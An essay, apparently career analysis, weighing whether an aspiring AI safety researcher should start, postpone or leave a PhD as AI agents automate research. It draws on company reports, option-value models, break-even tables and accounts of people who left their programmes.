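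AI research can require a lot of checking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others. Proof-checking software can catch such errors when the argument is in a suitable formal language, but it can't determine whether a safety experiment measured deception or only an odd way of answering questions. Chu's argument therefore seems stronger for safety than for mathematics.

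### Useful to society, or the best next five years?

Isola and Chu give good reasons for society to keep training experts, but an individual who wants to reduce the risks from AI has to compare a PhD with the other things they could do in the same five years.

Society already has many experts, so one more person with a PhD adds little to human oversight of AI unless they know something that few others do. A PhD on judging whether AI-produced safety research is sound would meet this condition much better than one on making image models slightly more accurate.

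Chu's argument is also about expertise, which people can gain on a strong safety team. A PhD has an advantage if the public needs experts whose salaries don't come from an AI company. It has a disadvantage if companies show the most important evidence only to their own staff, as the redactions in Anthropic's evidence suggest.

Working on safety does not protect a researcher from automation. Anthropic found that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, and that safety's share was 12% for research done by AI. Both figures may be too low, because Anthropic counted work as capabilities research if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher can work on alignment. If one can, safety will need fewer people to run experiments but will still need people who can judge whether to trust the results.

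### Which skills keep their value

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the bottlenecks. That would change the value of different skills. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 10 spent choosing the question, 70 building and running experiments, and 20 checking the results. If agents cut the 70 hours to 7, the project takes 37 hours, and 30 of those are spent choosing the question and checking the results.

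| Advantage from training | Time saved before agents | Time saved with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Builds and runs experiments 1.5 times as fast | 23% | 6% |
| Checks results 1.5 times as fast | 7% | 18% |
| Picks ideas that work one time in five instead of one in ten | 50% per success | 50% per success |

Skill at building experiments loses most of its value, while skill at checking becomes more than twice as valuable. Someone who picks ideas twice as well still gets twice as many successes from the same number of hours, and now much sooner. The example probably understates the value of checking, because agents also produce more work to check, and OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop".

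Directing agents is a skill too. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Sohl-Dickstein thinks getting good work from a language model is surprisingly similar to getting it from a graduate student, because both need a clear task at the right level of detail. Doctoral students used to get little practice at this until they supervised someone else, but can now practise on agents every day.

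Practical knowledge of tools is losing value. Several OpenAI teams held sessions where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Sohl-Dickstein now has Claude make his plots instead of making them himself. A student who spends a year mastering one software framework should expect to benefit much less from it than someone who graduated in 2023 did.

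Sohl-Dickstein told researchers to be very suspicious of thinking they have a new conceptual insight, because success almost always comes from the execution. His remark makes the value of good ideas less certain. If he is right, AI that makes execution easier removes much of what has distinguished good researchers. It also lets many more people try the obvious ideas, so finding questions that others have overlooked becomes more important.

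### What happens to junior work

Newcomers have usually started with well-defined tasks that somebody else chose, which is the kind of work agents do best. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. This suggests that junior staff may increasingly compete with agents for a team's budget.

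This weakens the case for going straight into safety work as well as the case for a PhD. If the graduate could have joined a safety team in 2024 but can't find a junior post in 2027, a PhD takes much less time away from useful work. But a PhD taken for this reason still has to teach something employers will want in 2033.

Scientists with established careers still put effort into supervising AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. They often asked ChatGPT to suggest research directions, but usually supplied the idea themselves when developing a specific question.

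The study fits the view that expertise remains useful, but it cannot show that following up made the research better, or that people with less training would have missed the errors. The scientists had all joined a ChatGPT plan for academics, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues. All three authors work for OpenAI or receive money from it.

### Learning to judge with agents

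Agents could help people learn research taste much faster. If agents cut the time to test an idea from six months to one month, a student could see sixty results in a five-year PhD instead of ten, or the same ten in less than a year. Someone who hopes to lead research might then need a much shorter apprenticeship than the five years Gleave estimated. Isola expects only a modest improvement, because a person still has to understand each result before learning from it.

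Students can also use agents to avoid learning. Sohl-Dickstein predicts a widening gap between students who have AI do all their homework and students who use it as a personal tutor. Similarly, a PhD student who lets an agent design, run and interpret every experiment may publish several papers without learning to recognise a misleading result, and gaining that ability is one of the main remaining reasons to do research training.

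The cost of agents also puts most universities at a disadvantage. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000, or about 17 times a $35,000 doctoral stipend. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but a university does unless it gets a discount or a grant.

Suppose agents double the output of a newcomer at a company but raise a doctoral student's by only 30%. A student who used to do half as much useful work as the newcomer now does about a third as much. For a five-year PhD, with a constant yearly chance of AGI and a median of five years until it arrives, the break-even multiplier rises from 1.5 to about 1.7. Someone who would otherwise work independently loses less by choosing the PhD, since they would have to pay for agents too.

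Before September, the graduate can ask the supervisor what the group spends on agents and what happened the last time AI overtook a student's project. If the student dropped it within weeks and found a better question, the group probably offers the freedom Isola describes. If the student spent another two years finishing it for the thesis, the graduate should expect to do the same.

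## How easily can each choice be reversed?

If the graduate starts the PhD in September 2027 and AI then advances faster than expected, their loss depends on how quickly they can leave and what they take with them. If they turn the offer down and AI advances more slowly than expected, their loss depends on whether they can get another offer. A choice that is easy to reverse has option value because the graduate can still choose differently later, when they know more.

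### When waiting is worth something

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), study investments that a firm can postpone but cannot undo. In a version of their example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one item a year. The item sells for $200 this year, and next year its price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal chances, and stay there permanently. At an interest rate of 10%, a firm that builds now gains $600 on average. A firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price rises, gains $773 on average in today's money. Waiting is worth $173 more because the firm can avoid building the factory if the price falls.

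If the price can only move to $220 or $180, the firm will want to build in either case. Waiting then costs it about $55 and changes nothing. Waiting has value only if new information will arrive and could still change the decision.

A fellowship before September could show the graduate whether they like the research while they can still decline the PhD. A new AGI forecast wouldn't help someone who wants to be a professor and would enrol regardless. Postponing the PhD until 2028 to see how AI develops might help someone undecided, but if the yearly chance of AGI is constant and the median arrival is five years away, there is a 13% chance that AGI arrives during the extra year. How much someone loses by waiting also depends on what they do in the meantime, and a graduate who spends the year in a good safety job may lose nothing.

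### Leaving is quicker than entering

The paths differ more in how long they take to enter than in how long they take to leave.

| Path | Time to leave | What the person keeps | Time to get back in |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | Usually weeks | Skills, papers, references, sometimes a master's | About 9 to 20 months, if a programme makes an offer |
| Independent research | Days, though some funders want unspent money back | Skills and anything published | A week to a few months, if a funder agrees |
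| Fellowship | Ends within months anyway | A project and a mentor's reference | Next cohort, with most applicants rejected |
| Job | A notice period | Experience, references and savings | Depends on who is hiring |

In the exchange with Todd, Lawsen pointed out that it is easier to leave a PhD than to start one. A student whose timelines suddenly shorten can leave within weeks, but an engineer who decides that AGI is decades away has to wait for the next admissions round. This favours starting the PhD, but some students will learn that AGI is near only when it arrives, too late to switch. Lawsen wasn't sure which consideration mattered more.

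The usefulness of being able to leave a PhD depends on how much warning students get before AGI. Suppose a student needs six months to find a safety job and another six to become useful in it. A clear warning two years before AGI would leave one year of useful work, and a warning one year before would leave none. A student who already has safety papers and contacts at a company could contribute sooner, so being able to leave is more useful in a safety PhD than in an unrelated one. Students also gain time if they act on early signs, such as the automation of AI research.

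People who skip the PhD can apply later, but may find it harder than they expected, partly because professors who taught them five years ago may have little to say in a reference. One commenter on Lawsen's post had avoided a PhD a few years earlier, largely because industry paid much more. By 2023 the commenter was an independent researcher who wanted to learn more rigorous methods and publish more, and worried that a lack of prestige would hinder some plans. The commenter still thought the choice worthwhile, because it left them free to learn only what helps with alignment, and was looking for ways to gain credibility without the degree.

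### Applying before deciding

In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, Chughtai advised junior safety researchers without firm plans to apply even if they weren't sure they wanted a PhD, or a research career at all. Applying in December gives them the option of starting a PhD the following September. He estimated that applying takes a few days of full-time work for a minimal effort and up to a few weeks for a careful one, plus fees of around $80 per university.

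Whether this pays depends on how likely the applicant is to use the offer. With invented numbers, suppose that:

- applying takes two weeks, or 0.04 of a working year
- the chance of a good offer is 30%
- the chance of wanting the offer by September is 40%
- having the offer in that case is worth half a year's work more than the next best option

The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06 of a year, which is more than the 0.04 of a year that applying takes. If the chance of wanting the offer is only 20% rather than 40%, the gain falls to 0.03 and applying isn't worth the time. The break-even chance is about 27%, or 8% for someone who can finish the applications in three days.

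Most of the work goes into the first application. One commenter said that a statement of purpose needs little rewriting for the next university, and that anyone who applies should apply widely because admissions are partly luck. Another, who had applied in chemistry, disagreed. They had tailored each application to the programme, and knew of better-qualified people who spent less time on each application and were rejected more often.

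The calculation probably overstates the value of applying, because someone strong enough to get a good PhD offer is also more likely to have a good job by September, and so less likely to want the PhD. Short timelines also reduce the value of an offer, so someone who expects AI to replace human researchers in 2027 has little reason to spend even three days applying.

Applying can also be informative. Chughtai wrote that he probably spent too long on his applications, but that they forced him to work out what interested him and led to good conversations with professors. He was unsure about a PhD when he applied and became keener over the following year. By then he had several good offers, but he said he might never start. FAR.AI's profile *Bilal Chughtai* lists him at Google DeepMind. Even if he never uses the offers, applying may have been the right decision, because it gave him the option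 of a PhD while he was still unsure.

The graduate with an offer for September 2027 has already done the work of applying. Chughtai says people in that position can wait until September to decide, though he recommends telling the supervisor that they might not come. A student who withdraws in August without warning may leave a place unfilled that someone else wanted.

### Starting with a date to reconsider

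One of Wehner's reasons against doing a PhD is being locked in for three to seven years. Chughtai says that a PhD doesn't lock anyone in, because students can leave if they find something better. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that it is "completely false" that people need to finish a PhD they have started. He sees a PhD as a place to learn for as long as no other place is better.

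Wehner's own experience supports them more than his warning suggests. As he recounts in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, he decided before starting that he would later check whether the PhD was still right for him, and be prepared to leave. When he did, he was unhappy and unproductive, and no longer believed his work would have an effect. He left, and says the decision turned out very well.

He thinks many more students should quit. They stay partly because leaving is emotionally hard. They may feel that they are failing, letting people down or taking an enormous risk. These feelings affect their careers in the same way as a rule against quitting would.

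Being able to leave a PhD early helps only students who would leave if it went badly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an applicant has a 50% chance of being suited to a PhD. If they are suited, they gain the equivalent of one year's work compared with the direct path. If they aren't, they lose a year and a half by finishing, but only half a year by leaving after the first year. On average, an applicant who would finish regardless loses a quarter of a year by starting, while one who would leave if it went badly gains a quarter of a year. If an unsuited applicant has only a 50% chance of bringing themselves to leave, the expected gain from starting is zero.

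A student who intends to reconsider a PhD after a year also needs to find out in that year whether it suits them. The first year of an American programme may consist largely of classes, and good marks are weak evidence of research ability. One reader made a similar objection to Kidd's procedure for choosing between timelines, arguing that reviewing a plan often doesn't help if following it has taught the person little about when AGI will come or how much they can achieve. The student should therefore try a small project of their own before the year ends, and ask someone experienced for an honest opinion of it.

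Another reader of Kidd's post set the length of the trial with a rule from optimal stopping, which is to explore for 1/e (about 37%) of the available time and then commit. If AGI is fifteen years away, that gives five or six years of exploration. The result changes a good deal with the starting date. When the reader also counted four years already spent as a software engineer, about three years of exploration remained, and counting a computer science degree as well left less than one. Someone who counts from now and expects AGI in five years would get 1.8 years. The rule is at best a rough guide for careers, because it comes from problems in which people see options one at a time and can never go back to an earlier one.

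### Finishing or quitting

For someone already enrolled, the break-even formula includes only the time left until graduation, because the years already spent are gone whether they stay or leave. The table shows how much more productive finishing must make a student, compared with leaving now, for the two choices to break even. The figures are for a student who does half as much useful work until graduation as they would in a job, with AGI having the same chance of arriving every year.

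| Years left | Gain needed, median of 5 years | Gain needed, median of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 21% |
| 2 | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 26% | 91% |
| 4 | 37% | 150% |

A student who now thinks that starting was a mistake may therefore be right to finish. But only the gain from the remaining years counts, because a student who leaves keeps the skills they have already learned. If the student would spend the last year entirely on writing up old results, finishing is worthwhile only if it makes them at least 15% more productive, even with the five-year median. A student who wants to become a professor can easily expect that much, since the job requires the degree, but one who has three good papers and wants to join a technical safety team probably can't.

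Bouchard, in *I dropped out of my PhD*, also advises students to compare the futures they want, and not to continue merely because of the time they have already spent. He left a PhD in AI after one year to build an education company and other projects, though he liked his supervisor and valued what he had learned.

The table assumes that the student could start a useful job at once. Nanda's rule meets this condition, because he tells students to leave when a serious organisation offers them a research job that they expect to be better than the PhD. He argues that getting such an offer is much of the point of doing a PhD, so a student who has one is "done early". He persuaded Josh Engels, who was doing a PhD in interpretability, to leave a few years before the end and join his team. Nanda admits to being very biased here. He was hiring, and he has no PhD himself. But he also knows people who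 loved their PhDs or were very glad they finished.

PhD students may be able to take leave instead of quitting. Nanda says it is often quite easy to take a year's leave, which lets a student try a job and return if it goes badly or if AGI starts to look further away. In the post *I dropped out of my PhD*, samzliu describes taking leave to found a start-up, with no plan to return, though that was possible in theory. Foreign students should check the rules first, because their right to stay in the country may depend on being enrolled.

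Many American programmes also let students leave with a master's degree once they have met its requirements. European students usually have a master's before they start, so they are less likely to gain a new qualification by leaving early.

A student who is unhappy with the department may not need to leave the PhD. Chughtai suggests visiting another group or working from a city with many safety researchers. A commenter on Wehner's post objected to any general advice to drop out, because students can attend fellowships and training programmes during a PhD and choose their research strategically. These options work if the supervisor allows them, but they help less if the student has stopped believing in the research, as Wehner had.

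### The supervisor and the next student

Chughtai warned that leaving a PhD could upset the supervisor and harm the AI safety community. He didn't explain how, but a professor who has lost two safety students to companies might well hesitate to take a third. He added that anyone quick to seize opportunities may leave, not only people interested in safety.

The damage is probably smaller if the student gives early warning, finishes the current paper and hands over the code. Doing so also protects the student's reference. Some supervisors deserve less consideration than others. Nanda has heard of some who delay their students' graduation for as long as possible to get more work out of them.

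### What became of people who left

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT as an undergraduate in 2023 and left because she feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. According to Landymore, in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone Before...*, she had hoped to meet people at MIT who wanted to make AI safe, and was disappointed. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and had no plans to return to MIT. According to her forum profile, she writes the *ML Safety Newsletter*, and the most recent issue listed there is from March 2026.

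She therefore found work in the field and was still doing it some time later. But leaving a first degree is harder to reverse than leaving a PhD, because most doctoral programmes require a bachelor's. If AGI takes thirty years, Blair will have given up more options than Wehner or Engels did.

Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in the university's AI safety club, sympathised with decisions like hers. He argued that if AI will automate someone's career by the end of the decade, each year at university is a year lost from a short career. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, answered that AGI within five years was "extremely unlikely" because models still made things up and reasoned badly. Jurković's argument depends on a year of study being worth nothing in itself, which is closer to the truth for an undergraduate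 than for a doctoral student who publishes.

Blair is unusual in giving AGI as the reason for leaving. Most of the others left because they had found something better to do. Engels and Chughtai were two of the three primary contributors to a 2026 paper with Google DeepMind's interpretability team, according to Engels's forum page. Wehner went from his PhD to a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then to the research institute IAPS. He now also mentors newcomers for MATS, without having finished the degree.

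Money and computing power draw students away too. Jiang Yifan, in *模型一代* ("The Model Generation", 2026), interviewed more than thirty people at Chinese universities and AI companies over five months. One AI doctoral student said the dropout rate among the people around them had risen from 30% to almost 50%. Interns at large companies could use 80 GPUs, compared with eight in a university laboratory. Jiang's former roommate left an American PhD in 2026 for a Silicon Valley company that pays more than $1 million a year.

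The dropout figures are one student's impression of one social circle, so they can't be used as a national rate. Even an accurate rate would be a poor measure of the risk of starting a PhD, because it would count a student who failed the same as one who left for DeepMind. An applicant would learn more by asking a research group where its last few dropouts went.

As with independent research, the known cases probably make leaving a PhD look safer than it is. The students who did well also left while companies and non-profits were hiring. A student who leaves in 2029 because AI has begun to do most research may find that the same progress has removed many of the junior jobs they were counting on.
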